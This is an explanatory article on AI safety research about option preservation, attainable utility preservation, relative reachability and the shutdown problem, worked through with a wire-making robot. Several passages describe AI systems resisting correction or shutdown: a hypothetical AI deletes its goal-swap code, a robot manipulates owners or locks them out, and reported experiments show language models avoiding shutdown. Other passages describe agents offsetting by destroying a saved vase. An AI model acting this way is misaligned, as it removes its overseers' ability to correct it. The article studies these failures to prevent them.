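# Preserving an AI's options while its goal is uncertain: limited impact, correction and shutdown

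## What does it mean for an AI to keep an option open?

Option preservation is an approach to building AI systems when designers are unsure what goal the system should have, or expect that they have stated it wrongly. The AI does its present job while staying able to do other jobs that people may later want from it. It avoids irreversible actions as far as it can. Most of the founding work dates from 2015 to 2022 and uses mathematics and small simulated worlds. The approach overlaps with two other concerns in AI safety: preventing an AI from damaging things its instructions left out, and ensuring that people can correct it or switch it off.

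*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robotic assistant in a factory. Its designers get the goal slightly wrong, and the robot breaks expensive equipment. They notice at once and correct the goal. The robot now has the right goal, but it can't pursue it well because the equipment is still broken.

### Attainable utility

The approach borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. An agent is anything that chooses actions. At each step it is in some state *s* (everything about the situation that affects what happens next), takes an action *a*, and moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. One available action may be to do nothing. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state.

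A reward function *R* assigns a number to each step, with higher numbers for better steps. A utility function does the same for a whole outcome, and the sum of rewards over time serves as the utility. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step and 8.1 after two.

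Now take the best possible policy for a given *R*, start it in state *s*, and average over chance. The discounted total that it collects is the optimal value of that state:

V∗(s) = the highest achievable average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward of the present step, r₁ that of the next, and so on. A companion quantity, Q∗, fixes the first action and assumes the best policy only from then on:

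Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average of V∗(s′)

where s′ is the state that action *a* leads to. V∗ rates situations and Q∗ rates actions, so a designer who wants to know what an action does to some goal can compare its Q∗ with the Q∗ of doing nothing.

These optimal values are called attainable utility when they describe what an agent *could* achieve under a goal, whether or not it ever pursues that goal. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, used money as an example in his 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, distinguishing the dollars a person has from the additional dollars they could make within a year by acting as well as possible.

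These definitions treat a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) do the same in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, but warn that this can mislead. In many training methods, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and the trained system need not end up with reward as its aim. The definitions describe an ideal agent and may not fit a particular trained system well.

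### A robot with a coil of wire

A robot holds a coil of wire. The whole coil is worth 10 units if made into paperclips, 10 if made into staples, and nothing if left as wire. The robot receives its reward once, at the end of the day, with no discounting (γ = 1). The owners need only one of the two products, but the robot does not know which, so it has two candidate utility functions, one for paperclips and one for staples.

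| Situation | Attainable utility, paperclips | Attainable utility, staples |
|---|---|---|
| All the wire unbent | 10 | 10 |
| Half the wire bent into paperclips | 10 | 5 |
| All the wire bent into paperclips | 10 | 0 |
| Robot off, wire unbent | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot has produced nothing, but its attainable utility is 10 for either goal. Bending the whole coil into paperclips leaves the paperclip figure at 10 and reduces the staple figure to zero, which is what it means to close an option. The robot can keep the staple option open without making any staples, as long as it chooses actions after which it could still make them. An option can also be partly closed. If the robot could straighten a bent coil but lost 2 units' worth of wire in the process, the staple figure after bending would be 8, so bending the coil by mistake would do little harm.

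Preserving options can mean keeping attainable utility *high* for many candidate goals or keeping it *unchanged*. The two versions usually agree, but they differ if the robot finds a second coil. Taking it would raise both figures to 20, which is good under the first version and bad under the second. The difference hardly matters for wire, but the first version favours every increase, including those that come from gathering resources in general.

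The number of options an AI keeps open does not measure their value. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an example in *Corrigibility thoughts I*. An AI makes paperclips, and its operators will almost certainly switch it to staples later. One course lets it score 100 for paperclips or, after the switch, 100 for staples. Another leaves it choices with a much wider range of outcomes: 101 or 0 for paperclips, and −1,000,000 or −999,000 for staples. An AI that simply preferred flexibility would take the second course, which is a disaster if the switch comes. Attainable utility, the best score the AI can still reach for each goal, correctly favours the first course, which scores 100 and 100 against 101 and −999,000 for the second. Armstrong concluded that the AI must give staples at least a little weight from the start.

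### From low impact to conservative agency

The idea grew out of attempts to make an AI that changes little. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) worried that even a simple goal such as filtering spam becomes dangerous when a very powerful AI pursues it, because the AI might shut down the internet to achieve it. They thought it hopeless to list every forbidden side effect, so they proposed giving the AI a utility equal to that of its job minus a weighted penalty for impact. They measured impact against the world in which nobody had succeeded in turning the AI on.

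Defining impact was then the hard part, because any action moves some atoms. One of their suggestions was to describe the world by millions or billions of variables, such as air pressure in Dhaka or closing figures on the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize the AI for shifting the probabilities of their values. Another was to take a large set of utility functions and check that turning the AI on would barely change the expected value of any of them. The second comes close to option preservation, but it measures how well each goal is likely to be achieved, not how well the agent could do if it adopted that goal.

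Turner's 2018 post made that change by defining impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. He argued that earlier measures went wrong because they defined impact as effects on the world. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he recalled wanting an agent that might know nothing about the human goal it would eventually serve but would still do well by that goal's standard. The resulting method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), subtracts from the agent's reward a penalty for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals, called the auxiliary set.

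*Conservative Agency* named the general aim of pursuing the main goal while preserving the ability to pursue others. Its central claim is that the auxiliary set need not contain the correct goal. Spilt paint gets in the way of every objective that needs a clean floor, so an agent that protects its ability to meet some arbitrary objectives will often protect its ability to meet the correct one. Turner (2022) still called this a hope in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. The word is apt because the claim depends on goals being linked in the way the paint example suggests. The staple-making robot would get no protection from an auxiliary set consisting only of uses for paperclips.

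### Two promises

Turner and colleagues describe specifying a goal as a game played in rounds. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, the designers see the result and correct the reward function, and the agent optimizes the new one. For this to go well over many rounds, the agent must still be able to do well under the corrected reward function, and it must not resist the correction.

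An AI can keep the first promise without keeping the second. Suppose the wire robot leaves its coil unbent but locks the panel through which its owners enter a new goal. Its attainable utility is still 10 for paperclips and 10 for staples, the maximum for each, but the owners can't make use of this because they can't change its goal. A robot that bends the whole coil and then accepts a new goal has the opposite fault, because it has no unbent wire left to pursue that goal.

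Shutdown scores even worse, as the last row of the table shows, because a robot that is off can make neither product. Under the measure that was meant to make the robot careful, letting its owners switch it off loses 20 units of attainable utility across the two goals, twice as much as ruining the wire for staples. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that an agent that shares an environment with people and maximizes its own ability to pursue goals may prevent them from correcting it. Turner also proved in the dissertation that, under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation.

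### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The standard word for the second promise is corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. It at least tolerates, and preferably assists, their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells its creators. It also preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

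They expected most goals to give an AI a reason to do the opposite. An agent that maximizes one utility function will usually rate a future in which it maximizes a different one as worse, even if it understands that its programmers meant the other one. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes an AI that can edit its own source code and comes across the lines that would swap its goal when somebody presses a button. Under its current goal, the natural move is to delete those lines.

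To study this in miniature, Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem. An agent takes an action, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent then takes a final action. The programmers have a first, possibly flawed, attempt at a utility function for the job. The task is to build from it a utility function that meets five demands:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
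2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if these obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise it does its job.

The obvious solution is to reward the agent for shutting down, but this can violate the second demand or the third, depending on the size of the reward. Say the wire robot's job is worth 10, the chance of a press is one half, and shutting down after a press earns nothing. If the robot simply works, it can expect 5. If it can give up 1 unit of work to mislead its owners and lower the chance of a press to one tenth, it can expect 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it does better by misleading them. If the reward for shutdown is raised to 20, honest work is worth 15, but the robot can expect 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 by giving up 1 unit of work to provoke its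 owners and raise the chance of a press to nine tenths. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, a low enough reward makes it worthwhile to manipulate people into not pressing the button, and a high enough reward makes it worthwhile to manipulate them into pressing it. Utility indifference is an attempt to keep the reward at the point where neither is worthwhile. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all five demands.

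The fourth demand connects corrigibility to options. In *Corrigibility thoughts I*, the paperclip AI can invest permanently in a paperclip company, or keep the right to sell its shares and buy into a staple company. It can instead hand the decision to a subagent that either cares only about paperclips or accepts a later change to staples. Armstrong points out that the two choices are equivalent, and that in most simple models one can replace a set of options with a choice of subagents. An AI that builds an incorrigible successor has closed an option in much the same sense as the robot that bends its wire.

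Later authors have adjusted the list. Carey and Everitt, cited in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), add that the AI should keep people informed enough to ask for shutdown when it would help, and that the shutdown itself should do no harm. Elliott Thornley reduced the problem to three demands, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a similar three. Both versions leave out successors, which makes the problem easier to state but removes the part closest to option preservation. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, arguing that an AI about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage one.

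Thorstad also doubts that the case for expecting AIs to resist shutdown is as strong as its advocates suppose. Even if staying on helps an AI achieve some goal, it may not serve everything the AI cares about, since human welfare may be among its goals and a catastrophe would ruin that. He reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When instructed to comply, o3 avoided it 2% of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still did 72% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the behaviour. That looks more like confusion about conflicting instructions than a drive to survive.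 It is therefore weak evidence about the idealized agents in the theorems, which maximize a utility function and have no instructions to be confused about.

Soares and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the goal is not enough to make an AI accept correction, even though an AI that may be wrong can learn from the people who correct it. In their example, programmers build an AI to maximize people's inner satisfaction and assume they can always tell it when they are unhappy with what it does. The AI is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has reason to find out, but it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal. It would therefore still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them.

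## Why would an AI unsure of its goal preserve its options?

An AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to keep its options open if it expects to learn the goal later. Suppose the owners of the wire robot will tell it in the afternoon whether they need paperclips or staples. If the robot bends the whole coil into paperclips in the morning, it scores 10 if they need paperclips and 0 if they need staples. If it waits for their decision, it has time to use only nine tenths of the coil, so it scores 9 whichever product they name.

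Let q be the probability that the owners want paperclips. Committing to paperclips in the morning earns 10q on average, and waiting earns 9. At even odds, committing earns 5, so waiting is better. The two are equal at q = 0.9, so the robot should start bending paperclips only if it is more than 90% sure the owners want them. If waiting lost 4 units instead of 1, the threshold would be 60%. The robot needs no built-in caution to behave this way, because it is choosing the higher expected reward.

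Turner proves a general version in his dissertation. Let E[…] stand for an average over the reward functions that *R* might turn out to be, and let π stand for a policy. Then

max over π of E[value of π under R] ≤ E[max over π of value of π under R]

The left side is for an AI that never learns its goal and has to pick one policy to cover every possibility. The right side is for an AI that knows its goal from the start and picks the best policy for it. Turner calls the difference the value of reward information, and it is never negative. While the coil is unbent and the odds are even, the left side is 5 and the right side is 10, so the information is worth 5 units. At q = 0.9 it is worth 1 unit, the same amount the robot loses by waiting. Once the robot has bent the wire, both sides equal 5 and the information is worthless, because the robot has nothing left to decide. An AI keeps its options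 open so that it can still act on what it learns about its goal.

### The delayed specification game

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli built a general model of this situation, the delayed specification game. It is an assistance game, a model in which a person knows the reward function and an AI has to pursue it without knowing it. Both players see the current state of the world and know the prior, a probability distribution *D* over the reward functions that might be the true one.

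At each step the AI acts, and the person either does nothing or announces the full true reward function. The announcement comes at a random time *t*, independent of everything that has happened so far, and changes only what the AI knows. The person can do nothing else, so they cannot switch the AI off. The AI's score is the discounted total of true reward over the whole game, including the steps before the announcement.

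Once the AI hears its reward function, it should follow the best policy for that function. The only policy left to find is the one it follows while waiting. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli compare this to an Uber driver without a passenger, who should wait near many likely customers. An empty restaurant similarly has to prepare for a range of orders before anyone places one.

### POWER

To compare early policies, one needs a measure of how well placed the AI is when the announcement comes. An obvious candidate is its attainable utility averaged over the prior. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found two faults with it. The average includes the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer do anything about. It also tends to grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Their corrected measure is POWER:

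POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present step, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. (When γ is exactly 0 or 1, they take the limit.)

In their small examples, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one neighbour and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. If the agent could settle in any of ten states after one step, POWER would be 10/11. The second option adds about 0.17 and the tenth adds less than 0.01, so with goals like these most of the benefit comes from having a few alternatives.

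However, POWER depends on the prior. If the prior assigns all its probability to a goal that rewards only being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state.

Applying the measure to the wire robot requires a reward at each step. Suppose the robot receives 1 unit per step for having the right finished products, and γ is 0.9. Products that exist now are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and products that will exist one step from now are worth 9, as before. At even odds, the robot with a heap of paperclips has an average attainable utility of 5, of which 0.5 comes from the present step, so its POWER is 4.5 ÷ 9 = 0.5. The robot with unbent wire receives nothing at the present step but can receive 1 unit per step from the next step on under either goal, so its average attainable utility is 9 and its POWER is 9 ÷ 9 = 1.

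### Reward now against POWER later

Theorem 2.7 in the paper on the delayed specification game splits the value of an early policy into two parts:

(1 − γ) × E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)]

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the AI passes through, and the averages are taken over chance and over the possible dates *t* of the announcement. R̄ is the average reward function, which assigns each state the average of its rewards under the candidate goals.

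The first part is the reward the AI collects while it waits. Because the AI can't yet adjust its behaviour to the true goal, each state is worth its reward under the average reward function. The factor 1 − γ puts the sum into the same per-step units as POWER. The sum includes step *t* itself because POWER leaves that step out.

The second part is what the AI can expect once it knows its goal. This depends only on the state when the goal is announced. An AI can close an option and reopen it before the announcement without losing anything in this part, but it doesn't know when the announcement will come, so leaving the option closed for long is risky. The factor γᵗ⁺¹ discounts the second part more heavily the later the announcement comes.

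Suppose the wire robot starts with an unbent coil and the announcement comes at step 1. If it waits, it earns nothing in the first part and 0.81 × 1 in the second, for a total of 0.81. If it makes paperclips, it earns 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045 in the first part and 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 in the second, for a total of 0.45, so the ratio is again 9 to 5.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the theorem holds for any bounded prior and any distribution of dates. The theorem only rewrites expected reward, so it can't show that a real AI would behave like this. But the two sums determine exactly how much present reward the AI should give up for POWER. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli use a closely related sum to score trained agents in small grid worlds.

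### A fixed chance of correction

Theorem 2.7 gives the value of an early policy but no method for finding the best one. Finding it is hard in general because the AI has to plan without seeing part of the situation, and computer scientists have proved that such problems can be intractable. The best action might also depend on how long the AI has already waited.

Both difficulties go away if the chance *p* of an announcement is the same at every step. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli defend this as the natural choice for designers who know only roughly how long the wait will be. If the designers expect the wait to last 20 steps on average, they set *p* to 1/20, and the resulting distribution of dates adds as little information as possible beyond that average. An AI that has already waited 50 steps also has the same expected wait ahead of it as one that has just started.

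Under this condition, Theorem 2.9 turns the game into an ordinary decision problem with a new reward function and a new discount factor:

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V∗(s)]

new discount factor = (1 − p) × γ

At each step, the announcement comes with probability *p*, and the AI's position is then worth whatever it can attain under the true goal. Otherwise, the AI collects the average reward and moves on. Later steps of the early policy count only if the AI is still waiting, so the discount factor shrinks. With γ = 0.9 and *p* = 1/2, it falls to 0.45, although V∗ still uses 0.9. Standard methods solve such problems efficiently, but someone still has to work out V∗ for the candidate goals.

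For the wire robot, a state with unbent wire has R′ = 9p, and waiting for the announcement is worth 9p ÷ (1 − 0.9(1 − p)), which simplifies to 90p ÷ (1 + 9p). Committing to paperclips is worth 10q for any *p*, because a robot with no wire left can't act on the announcement.

| Chance of correction per step | Average wait | Value of waiting | Commit if one product is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
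| 1 | 1 step | 9.0 | 90% |
| 1/2 | 2 steps | 8.2 | 82% |
| 1/4 | 4 steps | 6.9 | 69% |
| 1/9 | 9 steps | 5.0 | 50% |

If the chance of correction is below 1/9, the robot should never wait, because one of the two products is always at least 50% likely. Greater uncertainty justifies a longer wait. With ten equally likely products, committing to one is worth only 1 unit, so waiting is better as long as the average wait is under 81 steps.

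The same result has a second form that looks more like a penalty for side effects. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward at each step doesn't change which policy is best, so one can subtract the attainable utility that the AI would have had by doing nothing. The AI then maximizes

average reward − p/(1 − p) × (attainable utility if it had done nothing − attainable utility now)

with attainable utility averaged over the prior. This resembles attainable utility preservation, with the average reward in place of the designers' stated reward function. The weight on the penalty is the odds of correction at each step, so it is 1 when *p* is one half and 1/9 when *p* is one tenth. Turner's dissertation has the limit the wrong way round, with the weight growing without bound as *p* approaches zero, and the later version of the paper drops the remark. The resemblance to AUP is also only partial.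 Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli write that they have not derived any existing method as a solution to the game.

### When one side of the trade drops out

In some cases only POWER matters, such as when every state has the same average reward, for example because the AI has no idea which states its goal will favour. Such an AI has no reason to do any work before the announcement, so it moves to a good position and waits. If the designers want it to do something useful in the meantime, the prior has to favour some job, which in practice would be their first guess at the goal.

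POWER is also all that matters when γ = 1, because the wait is finite and the future after it is endless.

Only average reward matters if POWER is the same in every state. Turner proves that this happens at γ = 1 in any world where the AI can get from every state to every other. Both special cases then apply, so all early policies are equally good. Nothing the AI does while waiting can hurt it in the long run, because it can always undo what it did.

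When γ is below 1, an agent loses some value by taking time to undo a step, but the loss may be small. Turner and colleagues show in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. The argument for preserving options is therefore mostly a reason to avoid irreversible steps.

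An AI has less reason to be cautious the later it expects to be corrected. For any γ below 1, the factor γᵗ⁺¹ shrinks the second part of the sum towards zero, and in the limit the AI can do no better than maximize average reward. If the wire robot's chance of hearing from its owners is 1% per step, waiting is worth 0.8, while committing at even odds is worth 5. This is a problem for designers who plan to step in rarely, because an AI that expects to hear from them only in the distant future should act on its best guess, even if it can't take the action back.

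### What the assumptions do

In the game, the AI's conduct doesn't affect when the correction comes. A real AI might obstruct the correction or, as Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli add, go so far away that people can't easily reach it. Once the AI can influence the date, its incentives depend on how its designers built it. An AI that aims at the true reward and trusts the announcement would want to hear it sooner. Raising the chance of correction from 1/9 to 1/2 per step raises the value of waiting from 5 to 8.2, so the wire robot would give up as much as 3 units of reward to get that higher chance, perhaps by repeatedly pressing its owners to decide.

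An AI that maximizes R′ has no such interest. Because *p* is a constant, a robot with unbent wire receives 9p at every step whether or not anyone ever speaks to it, so it loses nothing by locking its owners out of the goal panel. The two designs lead to the same behaviour only while the AI cannot influence the date, and under the R′ design POWER could become a motive to resist shutdown.

The game also assumes that the person states the goal correctly. If they might not, the AI can't safely follow the best policy for whatever goal it hears. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a more fallible person, who decides whether to switch off a robot by consulting a noisy version of their own utility. Suppose the wire robot's owners name the wrong product one time in ten and the robot always obeys. Waiting is then worth 8.1, and the robot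 should commit at 81% instead of 90%.

But a robot that knows about these mistakes would not always obey. If it were 95% sure that its goal was to make paperclips and its owners then asked for staples, by Bayes' rule it would still be 68% sure of the paperclip goal, so it would make paperclips.

Correct announcements are also final. They leave the AI with no uncertainty and no reason to preserve anything, so it bends the entire coil. Designers who expect to correct their AI several times would have to leave it some doubt after each correction.

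It also matters that the AI learns nothing before the announcement. But in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns acting, and the robot updates its beliefs from what the person does. Such an AI has to weigh how much it would learn from each action, as well as reward and POWER. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) lists three considerations for an agent that learns while it acts: earning reward, learning about the true reward and preserving what it calls option value. It favours an agent that starts on ambitious plans but pauses for more information when its next action would destroy options. The wire robot could do this by asking its owners in the morning. At even odds, an immediate answer is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so the robot should give up at most 1 unit to get the answer. It may also stop waiting before its owners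 have said anything, if it picks up enough hints to pass the 90% mark.

Finally, somebody has to supply the prior, which Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli concede is hard in practice. They regard existing methods for limiting side effects as ways to get a good early policy without depending too much on the exact prior, but they do not prove that these methods achieve this.

The loss from a bad prior depends on how soon correction comes. Suppose it comes after one step. A robot that is certain its owners want paperclips, when the odds are actually even, earns 5 instead of 9. A robot that is unsure, when its owners certainly want paperclips, earns 9 instead of 10. Overconfidence therefore loses 4 units, and needless uncertainty loses 1. If the average wait is nine steps, the comparison reverses, because the overconfident robot loses nothing and the needlessly unsure one can lose 5 units by waiting.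 A broad prior is therefore not always the safer choice, but a goal that the prior leaves out is protected only by luck.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a doubt that a better prior would not settle. Assistance games assume that a person has a utility function and that the AI is unsure which one, but the person may not have one at all. Part of the calculation still holds in that case, because the robot only needs probabilities for what its owners will say. If they have no view about paperclips and staples until they decide at lunch, the robot's problem in the morning is the same as if they had known all along.

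However, those probabilities must not depend on the robot's own actions. *The Specification Trap* observes that a reward function inferred from people's behaviour in one environment may stop applying once an AI has changed that environment. If the robot has already made a large heap of paperclips, its owners may well settle for them, and a robot that can predict this has less reason to leave the wire unused.

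## How can the ability to pursue other goals be measured and protected?

To weigh its future options against its current task, an agent needs a measure of how each action affects those options. In the delayed specification game, this measure comes from a prior over goals. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs no prior and uses auxiliary goals instead, which designers can even pick at random.

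### The AUP penalty

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can always do nothing for a step, an action they write as ∅. For each goal in the auxiliary set, the agent compares the Q∗ of an action with the Q∗ of doing nothing. It then adds up the differences, ignoring their signs:

PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

Here Q₁ is the Q∗ of the first auxiliary goal, Q₂ that of the second, and so on. The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary goals, which are arbitrary: doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty without changing the best policy for any of the goals. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total that the agent could attain across the auxiliary set after doing nothing:

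SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + Q₂(s, ∅) + …

This works if all auxiliary rewards are positive. Otherwise the designers can divide by the penalty for some mild action. The agent then maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward function that the designers wrote for the job and λ is a weight that they choose.

Suppose the owners of the wire robot want a small batch of paperclips, which takes a fifth of the coil. The robot can heat the whole coil, which makes the work quick but leaves the rest of the wire too brittle to use. Or it can cut off a fifth first and work more slowly. The quick method earns a reward of 1 and the slow method 0.9. The auxiliary set contains three goals: making staples, making fish hooks and keeping the workshop floor dry.

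| Action | Staples | Fish hooks | Dry floor | PENALTY | R_AUP at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat the whole coil | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 1 − 0.67 × 20/30 = 0.55 |
| Cut off a fifth | 8 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0.9 − 0.67 × 4/30 = 0.81 |
| Fetch a second coil | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 − 0.67 × 20/30 = −0.45 |

The robot would heat the coil if there were no penalty, but it cuts off a fifth of the wire instead when the penalty weight λ is above about 0.19. If the owners later ask for springs, which are not on the list, the robot still has four fifths of its wire. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so fetching a second coil incurs the same penalty as ruining the first. Penalizing gains matters mainly for shutdown.

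The goal of a dry floor adds nothing to the penalty, but it adds 10 to SCALE. Without that goal, heating the coil would score 0.33 instead of 0.55. Auxiliary goals unrelated to the agent's work therefore weaken the protection.

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designers' belief about how badly they may have misstated R. They suggest starting with a high λ, at which the agent may do nothing, and lowering it until the agent does its job. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system runs. The proposed method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes by using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that control error rates without a detailed model of the data.

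The agent doesn't start out knowing any of the Q∗ values, so it has to learn them. It can do this with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, the agent moves the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. The agent applies this update to every auxiliary goal and to R_AUP at each step, so it learns about all of them from the same experience. The penalty changes as the auxiliary estimates improve, but Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates and the penalty eventually converge if the world is finite and the agent explores enough.

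### Counting the states an agent can reach

A simpler way to protect options is to reward an agent for being able to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why this fails when the job requires an irreversible step. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette can't return to the start, so it incurs the maximum penalty and has no reason to avoid breaking a hundred vases as well.

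Their alternative, relative reachability, considers every state instead of only the starting one. The reachability of state y from state x is γ raised to the number of steps the trip takes. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With s as the current state and s′ as the baseline state, the penalty is

average over all states y of max(reachability of y from s′ − reachability of y from s, 0)

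In one test world, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it down into a corner or to the right. Neither push is fully reversible. The agent can push the box to the right and then back, but it ends up on the wrong side of the box. A box pushed into the corner stays there for good, so the agent can no longer reach any state where the box is somewhere else. Relative reachability therefore penalizes the push into the corner more, whereas a penalty for being unable to return to the start treats both pushes alike.

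Krakovna and colleagues place AUP and relative reachability in one family of formulas. AUP becomes relative reachability if each state has its own auxiliary goal, which rewards only reaching that state, and the penalty counts only losses in the agent's ability to achieve these goals. Relative reachability protects access to all states equally, while AUP protects whatever its auxiliary goals reward, which can include things that no single state captures, such as how long the agent spends somewhere. AUP also takes less computation. For a world with 10,000 states, relative reachability needs a figure for each of 100 million pairs of states, while AUP needs one Q-function for each auxiliary goal.

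### The choice of baseline

Both methods measure change against a baseline, and a bad baseline can make an agent cause harm that it would not have caused without the penalty.

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. In a small world called Interference, a pallet moves along a belt towards a person while the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere. The pallet's arrival would take the world further from its starting state, so an agent with this baseline stops the pallet, although nobody asked it to. Krakovna and colleagues got the same result with a sushi restaurant, where their agents took a dish off the conveyor belt so that the customer at the end could not eat it.

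The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The pallet would have arrived anyway, so its arrival adds no penalty. But this baseline goes wrong in a world called Offset, where the agent earns a reward for pushing a vase off a conveyor belt before it is lost at the far end. The vase would be gone if the agent had never acted, so the saved vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step.

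Suppose the rescue adds 1 to the agent's reward and each step with a safe vase subtracts 0.1. If 15 steps remain and the agent leaves the vase alone, it ends up with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase is gone three steps after the rescue, it ends up with 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The agent therefore collects the reward and then destroys the vase, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

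AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The rescue then brings a single penalty of 0.1, which leaves a total of 0.9. After that, doing nothing keeps the vase safe, so putting it back on the belt would bring a new penalty.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the next step, and when it later hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction, once after the action and once after doing nothing, and compare the results. This requires a model of the world.

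Even these simulations don't cover every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, its actions are compared with doing nothing, which would let the vase break, so it has no incentive to close the door.

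For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline that the 2018 paper had moved away from. Closing the door is a desirable kind of offsetting. To prevent the undesirable kind, Krakovna and colleagues propose that designers reward the lasting result, such as a vase that stays off the belt, so that an agent loses the reward if it undoes its work. This returns some of the specification work to the designers, but they only have to state what the job is, not everything the agent must leave alone.

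Doing nothing can also be a poor standard in itself. In another example from the 2018 paper, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash.

### Rewarding future tasks

Relative reachability and AUP both start from an intuition about side effects. The 2020 paper tries to derive a measure from a simpler assumption: once the agent finishes its current task, it will get another one in the same world. Nobody resets the world in between, so an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. Each possible next task is to reach some goal state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. The agent receives an extra reward for being well placed:

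extra reward(s) = β × D(s) × average over goals of γⁿ

Here n is the number of steps from s to the goal, and β is the importance of the next task relative to the current one. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that, because Krakovna and colleagues treat 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at any given step. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli point out that this is approximately a special case of their result for a fixed chance of correction, with a prior spread evenly over goals that each reward a single state.

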